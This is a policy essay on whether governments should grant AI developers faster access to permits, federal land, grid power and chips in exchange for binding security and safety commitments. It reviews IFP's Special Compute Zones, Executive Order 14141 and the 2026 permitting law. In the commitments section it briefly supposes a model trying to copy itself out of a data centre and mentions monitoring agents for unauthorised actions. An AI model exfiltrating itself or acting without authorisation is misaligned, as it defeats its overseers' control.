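# Trading faster access to scarce infrastructure for binding AI safety commitments

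## What is scarce, who controls it and what developers would promise

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the machines that trained GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, drew about 30 megawatts, and Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly later planned a single supercomputer that would draw 5,000 megawatts. Anyone building on that scale needs land, permits, power and chips. Governments grant some of these directly and can speed up or slow down access to most of the others.

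In early 2025 IFP proposed that the US government use this position to bargain. Federal agencies would help finance power plants and speed up permits for the largest sites, and in return the companies would have to protect their technology from theft by foreign states. In the general form of this trade, a government gives a company faster or preferential access to scarce infrastructure if the company accepts binding safety or security duties. The government could offer permits, public land, power, chips or access to state-owned computers. These resources differ a good deal in how scarce they are and who controls them.

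### Permits and public land

No US federal agency licenses data centres as such. A company building on private land mostly needs local and state approvals: zoning from the county or city, and usually an air permit from a state agency for its generators. It needs a federal permit when the project affects something that a federal statute protects. To fill a wetland, for instance, a company applies to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps checks the plan against the statute, takes public comments, and then refuses or grants the permit, often with conditions.

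A federal permit, a lease of federal land or a federal loan can also trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires the agency to study the environmental effects of its decision before making it. Routine kinds of decision fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need almost no study. Less clear cases get a short environmental assessment, and a decision with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement. Amendments in 2023 gave agencies one year for an assessment and two for a statement, with extensions possible, and a lawsuit afterwards can add more time. NEPA sets no environmental standard of its own, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve the project. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) reports the signing of this law (BAAJA for short) on 3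 December. BAAJA shortens permitting timelines and narrows environmental reviews, according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026).

The federal government can also write terms into leases on its own land. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy has identified 16 of its sites as suitable for data centres and wants data centres running at the chosen sites by the end of 2027. At one of the 16, Portsmouth in Ohio, SB Energy and SoftBank plan 10 gigawatts of data centres with 10 gigawatts of new generation beside them. For private land, the government has a weaker tool, FAST-41, which puts the federal agencies involved in a project on one published timetable. The programme leaves every legal requirement in place, and the first data centre entered it only in April 2026.

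None of this secures approval from a county board that opposes a project. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of skilled labour and equipment, among the threats to even the best-known projects of the big technology companies. On 30 November, three days before the President signed BAAJA, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported that developers faced a more fractured set of rules than ever.

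### Power

Blum calls power the biggest roadblock to new AI infrastructure. Most of the delay comes from interconnection, the approval and equipment needed to join a large electricity user or a power plant to the grid. Users above about 20 megawatts normally connect to the high-voltage transmission system. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, by the clean-energy research group RMI, breaks the process into six steps. The customer and its local utility begin with an inquiry giving the site, size and date, followed by a formal request. The owner of the transmission lines, working with the regional grid operator where one exists, then carries out three studies. A feasibility study gives a rough cost. A system impact study identifies which lines and substations need upgrading and who is responsible for the cost. A facilities study produces designs detailed enough to build from. Finally,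 the customer signs an interconnection agreement, often with a large deposit, and construction starts. RMI says the process takes several months to several years from request to electricity.

*Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, summer 2026) reports that the wait for a grid connection now reaches seven years in some regions. The usual example is Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. Dominion, the utility there, said in 2024 that large connections could take up to seven years, where three or four had been typical (Axios, 2024). The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the *average* for a 100-megawatt connection, but this may be Dominion's upper limit repeated as an average.

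Figures for the length of the queue need even more caution. Large users in Texas had asked for about 410 gigawatts by April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. But the head of Vistra, a large power company, says that speculative requests have inflated such queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues, and their waiting times are easily confused. The American Public Power Association, summarising figures that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in July 2026, reports that 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage are seeking connection, and that the median project takes well over three years to reach an agreement and more than five to start operating. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found a median wait of 4.8 years for projects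 that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. In PJM, the grid that covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, the average wait passed eight years in 2025, according to an RMI analysis cited by Quartz (2026).

Analysts disagree about the cause, which affects what a government could offer. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity but a rigid first-come, first-served process for connecting to it. If so, better rules would free a lot of capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, see a physical shortage, with spare grid capacity already close to zero and negative by 2027. They describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027, then delay it to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't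 available sooner. Electrical Contractor reports a wait of two to four years for a large transformer. A government can move a project up the queue, delaying others, but approval alone doesn't supply the equipment the project needs.

No single office controls grid connections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, regional operators run the grid in much of the country, and state commissions oversee what utilities charge their customers. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional operators to justify or rewrite their rules for large users. Those orders do not cover Texas, whose main grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction, or utilities outside the organised markets (Bracewell, 2026). Companies are planning many data centres in states such as Arizona, Utah and Georgia. When the regional operator PJM proposed to cut off large users that bring no matching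 generation, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on state jurisdiction and looked discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed in November to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The federal government can therefore press for faster connections in general, but it would struggle to promise a specific developer a connection date.

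### Chips

Governments have little say over who gets advanced chips at home, though they have a great deal over who gets them abroad. A developer that builds inside the United States, for example, needs no export licence for its chips. Nvidia and a few other companies design the chips, mostly have them made in Taiwan, and decide which customers to serve first. IFP described AI hardware as in short supply in early 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects record data centre construction through 2030, so competition for chips is unlikely to ease soon.

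A company that wants to ship controlled chips to a data centre in, say, the Gulf needs an export licence unless an exemption applies. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and states what it is selling, to whom and for what use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application and object. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle a case or send it to the President, but time the exporter spends answering questions may not count, and contested cases have taken much longer. The Bureau can refuse the application or approve it, with or without conditions. Some approvals already include security conditions.

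### Government compute

Some states own or pay for computing capacity and allocate it to users, mainly scientists. The US Department of Energy runs several of the world's fastest supercomputers and awards much of the time on them through yearly competitions. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly needed 25,000 older chips that were roughly a third as fast, so Isambard-AI comes fairly close to the machine behind it. The 5,000-megawatt site that IFP describes would draw 167 times as much power as GPT-4's machine did.

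Access to public computers can be very valuable to a university or a start-up. A frontier developer (a company that trains models among the most capable of the day) has much less reason to accept conditions in return for it. Larger public machines could change this. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced one with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle.

### Safety and security commitments

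A developer's promises in return would be of two kinds, which people often confuse. A safety commitment is a duty to limit harm from a model's own behaviour or from customers' misuse of it. A developer might agree to test each new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if the safeguards fail. It might also agree to monitor its own AI agents for unauthorised actions and to report serious cases to a regulator.

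A security commitment obliges a developer to protect models, chips and buildings from theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. It might require the developer to strictly limit which employees can copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and to inspect hardware for tampering before installing it.

The usual scale for rating security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The scale grades protection by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

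| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber units |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

IFP thinks private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the most sophisticated attackers and need help from the intelligence agencies. A government could also offer that help in exchange for safety commitments.

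A company could reach SL5 and still sell a dangerous model to the public, because the scale covers only theft. Some security measures also improve safety, such as a cap on how much data can leave a building, which would hinder both a thief and a model that tried to copy itself out. But IFP's proposal is about security, and a government that adopted it would learn little about how the models behave.

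The two kinds of duty can also fall on different companies. The operator, which owns or runs the data centre, usually applies for the permits and the grid connection, but it may rent the space to a separate developer that trains the models. An operator can promise guards and locked server rooms, but it can promise that a tenant will test its models only if the lease requires it.

### What makes a promise binding

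In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to Data Center Frontier, they promised to supply new power generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge concerns electricity bills, not AI safety or security, but it shows how a public pledge works. A company that breaks one usually risks little more than bad press and an angry White House.

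If one party breaks a contract term, the other has a remedy, such as damages or a forfeited deposit. The Berkeley laboratory describes the interconnection agreement for a power plant as effectively a contract. How firmly a contract binds depends on its remedies, which can be lopsided. SemiAnalysis notes that data centre developers now post very large letters of credit to secure grid power, while in many cases the utility pays no penalty for delivering late.

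A permit condition makes the permit depend on the promise, so an agency can fine the holder or suspend the permit without first proving a loss. But the condition has to fit the law that authorizes the permit, and a clause about model testing would be out of place in a wetlands permit.

A statute binds everyone it covers, including companies that never asked the government for anything. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A promise can also become a requirement. According to Blum, BAAJA aims to force data centre developers to pay for their own power, which is much of what the seven companies had pledged nine months earlier.

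The trade would normally rest on a contract or a permit condition. It differs from an ordinary mandate because a developer may refuse it and lose only the benefit. That choice is real as long as the developer has another way to build, as many now do. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generators to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, which would let a company turn down a faster grid connection and still build. If a government controlled every route to power, land and chips, a developer that refused would have to leave the business, so the trade would in effect be a mandate.

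Supporters of the trade would offer developers faster access in return for binding commitments, which in the proposals made so far mostly concern security. Those who put construction first would speed up permits and power for everyone, without AI conditions. Others want legal duties on every frontier developer, whether or not it applies for federal land or a grid connection. Some would prefer slower data centre construction and see the scarcity of power and permits as a brake that governments should keep.

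## The case for offering speed in return for security

IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions of the United States where the federal government would help companies build AI training sites of at least 5 gigawatts each. A 5-gigawatt site would be about 50 times larger than the biggest one in early 2025. Companies would make only security commitments in return for faster permits and help with power plants.

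IFP argues that the theft of an AI model harms the public as well as the model's owner, but that a company that pays for strong protection when its rivals don't would fall behind them. It considers faster access to electricity the most valuable incentive the federal government can offer, and concludes that the government should grant this access on condition that companies improve their security. People can reasonably dispute any part of this argument.

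### The public cost of a stolen model

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and electricity, but running a stolen copy takes comparatively little. A company deciding how much to spend on protection will count its own potential losses, such as sales and its lead over competitors. It has no financial reason to count the harm to other people if a hostile government uses a stolen copy to break into computer networks or design weapons. IFP calls the result a market failure, in which companies spend less on security than the public would want. It cites the RAND study behind the SL1 to SL5 scale, which concluded that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

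There is some evidence of the threat. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) cites the March 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of passing the company's AI chip designs to China. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, another Washington think tank, notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to AI data centres. Neither point shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. But the absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because companies have no general duty to report physical break-ins and, according to the American Security Project, rarely do.

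The public's loss is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the stolen model can do and how long the thief would have needed to train an equal one. If a rival state's own companies are six months behind, theft saves them about six months. A thief also needs chips to run the model at scale, and Buchanan and Collins describe China's inability to make many advanced chips as a devastating disadvantage.

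Tim Fist of IFP seems to accept that the harm is conditional. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist argues that America may need to withhold frontier models from its adversaries if AI developers are right to predict huge AI workforces that dominate cyberwarfare and speed up weapons design. Someone who doubts those predictions has less reason to pay for protection against the best state hackers. Buchanan and Collins answer the objection about chips well by pointing out that spies can also steal the algorithmic tricks that let a company do more with each chip, which a country short of chips would value most.

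### Why one company will not pay alone

Even a company that wants strong security might hesitate to adopt it, because vetting staff, restricting access to the weights and checking hardware take time and money. IFP says American developers are racing one another to build more powerful models, so a company that takes these steps while others don't risks falling behind. If every developer took them at once, none would fall behind the others, but no single company can make that happen.

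IFP doesn't estimate how far a careful company would fall behind. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to invest at least $500 billion more in AI computing than currently projected, and $2 billion more in cyber and physical defences, which is 0.4% as much. That makes security look affordable, but the estimate is mainly about keeping data centres running through attacks and power failures, so it is a poor guide to the price of SL5.

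Strong security may well burden a company more through delay than through the price of equipment. Researchers who need permission to access the weights of the model they are working on will probably run fewer experiments. As an illustration, if security slowed a company by three months but a zone got it power a year sooner, the company would still come out nine months ahead. It would turn the offer down if security slowed it by eighteen months.

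The market failure is also a little unclear. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, a talk on the IFP proposal, says companies would love to invest more in secure data centres but that this takes a lot of capital. A government loan could solve that, and experts could help companies that lack expertise. But a loan wouldn't stop a race, because a borrower that spent the money on security could still lose to a rival that skipped it. Only the race explains why the government would have to require security as well as pay for it.

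The White House had already tried voluntary commitments, which it obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. One of these, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), was to protect unreleased model weights through better cybersecurity and limits on staff access. In early 2025 IFP still judged that the industry was underinvesting in security, as one would expect if AI developers are in a race and their promises aren't binding. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), similarly expects companies' voluntary sharing of information with the government to fall short as they have more to lose from openness.

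### Why power is the thing to offer

IFP's figures show why a developer cares more about getting electricity soon than getting it cheaply. A data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip. Spread over a four-year working life, that is $11,250 a year. A chip draws 0.7 kilowatts at its peak and runs at about 80% of that on average, cooling and other overheads add a quarter, and industrial electricity costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. So a year's electricity for one chip costs:

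0.7 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552

Each month that a finished data centre stands idle wastes about $940 of capital per chip, more than the chip's electricity costs in a year. A developer with chips on order should therefore be willing to give up a lot to have power when they arrive.

Developers ask for this kind of help. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the United States was on track to need at least 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2028, and complained that overlapping permits and approvals were causing yearslong delays. By May 2026 an estimated 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled, according to the American Security Project, which calls power the most significant constraint on construction.

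Datta blames much of the delay on lawsuits, or the fear of them. Agencies at every level of government spend years making their reviews hard to challenge in court, and opponents may sue anyway. The Cardinal Hickory transmission line entered public review in 2014 and got its local and federal approvals in 2019 and 2020, but litigation kept its builders from finishing until 2024. Developers can't easily buy a firm date, so a government that could promise one would have something to offer them.

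The government has its own reason to want these sites in the United States. IFP argues that American intelligence agencies can protect a data centre there better than one in the Gulf, where cheap fuel and sovereign wealth funds attract developers. On 1 March 2026, about a year after IFP wrote this, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

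But Washington may not be able to speed up projects that much. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, point out that a federal site removes one bottleneck, but the developer still has to get through leasing, environmental review, power procurement, grid connection, financing and construction. Equipment is also scarce. IFP itself says that GE Vernova, the largest gas turbine maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

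IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make suppliers fill orders for national defence before others. A data centre could then get its turbines and transformers sooner. The factory would still make the same number of turbines that year, so another buyer, perhaps a utility, would wait longer. Over several years, the government could ease the shortage by speeding up component supplies and lending money for new kinds of power plant, which IFP also proposes.

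### Why attach the conditions to the help

Even if developers badly want electricity, the government could give it to them and deal with security separately. The American Security Project asks for both faster energy permits and federal security baselines, without making one depend on the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights. These requirements could become stricter as models improve.

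A legal duty has an advantage over the zones, which would cover only the developers that sign up. If three developers accept the offer and a fourth builds on private land with ordinary protection, foreign spies can concentrate on the fourth. The public would then gain much less from the better security at the other three if the fourth's model is about as good as their models.

IFP believes the President could create the zones under existing law, without waiting for Congress. It also notes that federal money often comes with security conditions. Companies that took smart-grid grants in 2009 had to adopt cybersecurity plans. Companies that take money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories, must promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the terms. These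 are reasonable precedents for asking for security commitments in return for speed, though a government can take back a grant more easily than the two years a company has saved.

Some of the burden would fall on people outside the deal. IFP suggests national-security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act and normal environmental review. It also suggests keeping some environmental studies confidential, partly to make it harder for opponents to sue. People living near a zone could lose a chance to object to a very large power plant, in return for protection against a threat that many of them may not consider a priority.

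### What each side would give

IFP's security requirements start from standards the US government already publishes, many of them for its own contractors and cloud suppliers. Several come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and one from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 | Defense Department certification that a contractor can protect sensitive unclassified information from highly skilled attackers, such as state hackers |
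| FedRAMP High | Security baseline for cloud services that handle highly sensitive unclassified data |
| CISA Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Automated monitoring, and access for each user only to what a task requires |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protection of sensitive unclassified information |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework and its AI supplement | Ways to avoid weaknesses while writing software and developing AI models |
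| NIST FIPS 140-3 | Design and operation of hardware that processes sensitive data |

The duties would apply to the builders, operators and users of the data centres, so they would also cover a developer that rented its space.

IFP admits that these standards don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers. Most are general rules for securing information and software, but an AI developer has the harder job of protecting a single, extremely valuable set of model weights while thousands of chips use it to answer customers' requests.

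IFP would have the government help fill the gap directly. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about vulnerabilities and advise on the design of secure buildings. A "red team", a group that attacks a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses, would regularly test the data centres using the most sophisticated known methods. The FBI and other agencies would help screen staff with access to sensitive information or hardware, and watch for insider threats. Agencies could also track chip shipments and check equipment before it enters a building. NIST would work out what existing hardware standards miss.

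The government would also speed up projects. A single senior official, whom IFP calls a czar, would coordinate the agencies and list suitable land, including old coal sites that already have a grid connection. The Department of Energy would lend money for new types of nuclear and geothermal plants. It would release part of a loan before the full environmental review ends, to pay for design work and equipment with long delivery times. At present, a company planning a small nuclear reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it receives any of the loan.

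A company joining on these terms would be agreeing to unfinished requirements. This was still a problem well after the proposal came out. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, but in June 2026 the American Security Project reported that the government had not yet produced the standards.

### Executive Order 14141

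The fullest official version of the trade is the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It gave the Secretaries of Defense and Energy until the end of February to each find, if possible, at least three sites on their departments' land for frontier data centres and the clean power to run them.

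Companies would then compete for the sites. Each bid would have to set out a schedule, the financing, the AI training planned there and the proposed security measures. Bidders would have 30 days to apply. The secretaries would announce winners by 30 June, after weighing sixteen criteria that included safety and security measures, experience with similar projects and the effect on competition. They would also have to choose at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified one applied. Winners would aim to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

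In return, federal agencies would speed up permitting, aiming to issue all the permits needed for construction by the end of 2025. The Defense Department would study the environmental effects of AI data centres in general, so that reviews of particular sites could build on it. The Energy Department would look for underused grid connection points. The winners would pay for all of it, including the reviews, any new transmission lines and the market value of the land.

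Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the leases. The main security term required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. NIST and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, would choose from the available standards and write further guidelines. The term covered model weights developed at the site, so it could arguably still have applied when a company later served a model to customers from private data centres.

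Companies also had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and to limit the role of any investor the secretaries objected to on national-security grounds. They had to assess the national-security implications of their models regularly with the government, and offer it access to those models at market rates or better. The remaining terms covered matters such as clean power, spare computing capacity for start-ups and American-made chips. A secretary could leave out any term that seemed contrary to the department's legal powers or the public interest.

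### Evaluation without a duty to act

One lease term came close to a safety commitment. It required a company owning or operating a frontier data centre to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, run or stored there. These were meant to assess national-security and other significant risks, which could include a model's own behaviour and its misuse by customers.

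The Federal Register text did not specify what should happen after an evaluation. The evaluation term set no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, and no date by which testing must finish before release. If the Institute had found that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, a developer that had cooperated with the test could still have released the model the next day without breaking this term. The term on regular national-security assessments had the same gap. By contrast, the order called for regulations on the security of computing hardware within a year, with penalties.

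The agreement might not have bound the developer. The order allowed one company to own a data centre and others to work in it, but required only owners and operators to sign. A developer renting space could have left the signing to its landlord. The secretaries could have asked for more, for example by writing a winning bidder's own safety promises into its lease, but they didn't have to.

IFP wanted the government to offer more speed and demand more security than the order did. It thought the order offered federal land without a full plan for speeding up the NEPA reviews the land would need. It also criticised the order for not addressing the shortage of gas turbines, although the order did allow the Energy Department to buy transformers to encourage manufacturers. IFP objected to the clean power requirement because it expected developers to need natural gas in the near term, and it considered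 the security requirements too weak to stop capable adversaries from stealing the technology. It did not object to the lack of a duty to act on evaluations.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, through the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), before anyone had tested its lease terms in practice.

By then the Energy Department had asked for advice on putting AI data centres on its land, and the replies differed in their priorities. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) urged the department to prioritise security when choosing sites, and to work with companies and other agencies on controls that go beyond commercial standards. It also called for clear guidance on environmental review from the start, with realistic schedules. (Fist is an adjunct fellow at CNAS as well as a director at IFP, so the agreement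 between the two think tanks is not entirely independent.) C3 Solutions' *Prioritizing Speed-to-Power for AI Infrastructure on DOE Land*, from a conservative energy group, argued that the department should rank proposals by how soon they could deliver power. If speed were the main criterion, a company that planned months of staff vetting could lose the site to one that didn't, and the government would add to the pressure that IFP wants it to relieve.

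### From security towards safety

Much of the argument for security would also support safety commitments. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, and a developer that delays a release for testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. The government also has relevant expertise. Buchanan and Collins describe work in which the Department of Energy helped assess whether Anthropic's models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

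But a developer would probably find safety commitments harder to accept than security commitments. Protecting the weights also protects the developer's property, so the developer and the government want roughly the same thing and differ over how much to spend. A safety test could stop the developer from selling its product. The developer would want more in return for that risk, and some assurance that officials would not fail a model for poor reasons.

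In late 2024 the Hoover Institution (2024) had already published a design for a public-private partnership that listed land permits and electric power among the issues to settle, along with security and safety standards. Buchanan and Collins propose a looser bargain than IFP's, though they themselves remark that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy". Both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. They want the government to help with energy, foreign talent and defence against spies, and companies to help the military and intelligence agencies use AI. Both sides would also expand the voluntary safety testing that companies already do with the AI Safety Institute's successor, but no company would lose a permit over a bad result.

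The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, would prefer to keep data centres off public land altogether. If that isn't possible, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* asks Congress for much stricter terms than Biden's, including public ownership, renewable power at all hours and monthly reports. The terms would also forbid using research done at the data centres for weapons or immigration enforcement. They would limit some uses of AI that the group considers harmful, but they don't require testing models for danger.

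Washington has mostly handled model testing and infrastructure separately in 2026. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a June executive order that invites companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put forward bills on both subjects. One would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for refusing. The agency would then send the developer nonbinding guidance.

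Warner's other bill would deny AI data centres a valuable tax break unless the building earned a high green-building rating. Separately, he wanted the government to examine companies' AI models before release. Congress could combine these ideas by making the tax break, or a place on federal land, depend on model testing. To turn that into a safety commitment, it would also have to decide which results stop a release, who judges them and how a developer can appeal.

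## The case for building faster without AI safety conditions

Congress appears to have included no safety or security commitments for AI developers in BAAJA, the December 2026 permitting law. This is not surprising, since BAAJA is mainly an energy law. But there are also serious arguments for deliberately leaving such conditions out, and several of them are stronger against safety commitments than against security commitments.

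### Arguments against attaching conditions

Politicians who want faster construction often cite competition with China. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that Trump presented BAAJA as a way to help the United States compete. An earlier bill, the SPEED Act, would have reduced the number of federal actions that need a NEPA review. Its backers said it would help the country lead the AI race, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The House passed it 221 to 196 in December 2025.

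Suppose safety and security conditions delay an American developer by a year, and its closest Chinese rival is nine months behind. The rival then releases the more capable model first, under whatever rules its government sets, and the American conditions do nothing to make that model safe.

If China's main problem is its shortage of chips, a few months' delay at an American building site might not change who leads. A rival can also catch up without building anything by stealing a model, so concern about China is a reason to want strict security commitments. Safety commitments are harder to defend on those grounds, because a test that holds back a release delays an American company without slowing a foreign one.

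Delay is expensive at home too. By IFP's figures, a finished site with 100,000 chips would waste about $94 million of capital for every month it waited for an official to approve its security plan. Each condition that requires another approval also makes delay more likely. If a project needs ten approvals, and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten will is 35%. With three more approvals, it falls to 25%.

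But a condition delays a project only if the project would otherwise have been ready. A company that has to wait two years for a transformer could vet its staff and inspect its hardware in that time without delaying the project. A delay is more likely if the agency has too few qualified inspectors or, as with high-security data centres, is late in writing its standards.

Some critics say that governments give a programme so many goals that it fails at its main one. In 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called this "everything-bagel liberalism". One of his examples was the CHIPS Act subsidies, which were mainly meant to get semiconductor factories built, but the Commerce Department also asked companies about matters such as childcare for their workers and help for disadvantaged suppliers. Biden's order on AI data centres is open to the same criticism, since its lease terms covered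 clean power and computing for start-ups as well as security.

The CHIPS programme's many conditions didn't stop companies from applying, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed final awards worth more than $30 billion. Companies might have built the factories faster with fewer requirements, though.

IFP's answer is to ask for few things and be strict about them, as its criticism of Biden's order already showed. IFP's later proposal, *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, is narrower. It asks FERC to offer a faster grid connection to large users that can cut their consumption when necessary and that accept binding security controls on their grid-facing systems. These controls would mainly protect the grid, so a company could comply with all of them and still leave its model weights poorly guarded.

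Even a programme with few conditions can be slow, because a single requirement to reach SL5 could delay a project longer than ten requirements to file a plan. A programme with one condition will also attract requests for others, and officials would have to keep refusing worthy causes.

Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their models. If a company would have paid for the protection anyway, a condition requiring it mostly adds paperwork. IFP's reply about market failure is persuasive for defences against the best state hackers, but less so for ordinary precautions, which a sensible company would take without being told.

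Self-interest does less to protect safety. A developer whose model keeps making embarrassing mistakes will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix them, but it has much less reason to prevent misuse that mainly harms other people.

Building permits are also an odd way to govern software. A permit covers one place and may last for decades, while a developer may train a model in one building, refine it in another, serve customers from dozens more and replace it within a year. A testing duty that applied only to new sites on federal land would miss a model that the same developer trained at an older private site. And a permitting official whose expertise is in wetlands can't judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Someone could therefore support strict model testing and consistently want to keep it out of the permit system. This objection is weaker against security commitments,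 because many of them concern the building itself, such as who can enter it and where its hardware comes from.

### Federal policy from July 2025

The Trump administration has mostly treated speed and AI security separately. Its order of 23 July 2025, which revoked President Biden's order, still offered federal land and faster permits but dropped the lease terms on AI. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Projects that supply data centres, such as gas pipelines, transmission lines and chip production, can qualify if, for example, the sponsor commits at least $500 million or a cabinet secretary designates the project.

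The order told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for qualifying projects, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal money that covered less than half of a project's cost would presumably not trigger a NEPA review. Other agencies had to look for categorical exclusions that could cover data centres, and the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a standard permit for building them near wetlands and streams. The order also made it possible for more projects to join the FAST-41 timetable.

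The administration dropped Biden's requirement for clean power, but this order still favored some power sources over others. Its list of eligible power equipment named gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

On the same day, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) lists rapid construction of data centres among the plan's key provisions. The high-security data centres it planned were for government use. Under the plan, agencies were to work with private developers to protect their models from hackers and insiders. The plan also proposed keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI on federal land. A developer could get a faster permit without agreeing to protect its model weights to any particular level.

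The Energy Department then chose four of its 16 candidate sites to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. As the landlord, the department can still ask for security commitments in its solicitations and leases, but Biden's order no longer requires it to. All four sites have long histories of nuclear work, and a guarded site offers a data centre some physical protection. Guards wouldn't stop a researcher from copying model weights, so the department would need a specific lease term on access to the weights.

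Building on federal land has not always been quick. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* describes the first data centre that officials approved on federal land. They relied on an environmental review of a solar plant instead of doing a new one. An Interior Department appeals board put the approval on hold, finding that environmental groups would probably show that relying on the solar plant's review violated NEPA.

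In March 2026 the administration asked companies to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which covered only electricity costs. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* reports that the pledge later grew from seven signatories to 200, including utilities and Republican governors, but had "no real teeth".

Congress first tried to turn the pledge into law with a much milder bill than BAAJA. In July a House committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, and the full House also passed it, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*. One supporter said the bill "codifies" the pledge. But it only required state regulators to *consider* making data centres that draw 100 megawatts pay in full for the upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package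 to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*, so regulators could still reject the idea.

### How BAAJA changes reviews and lawsuits

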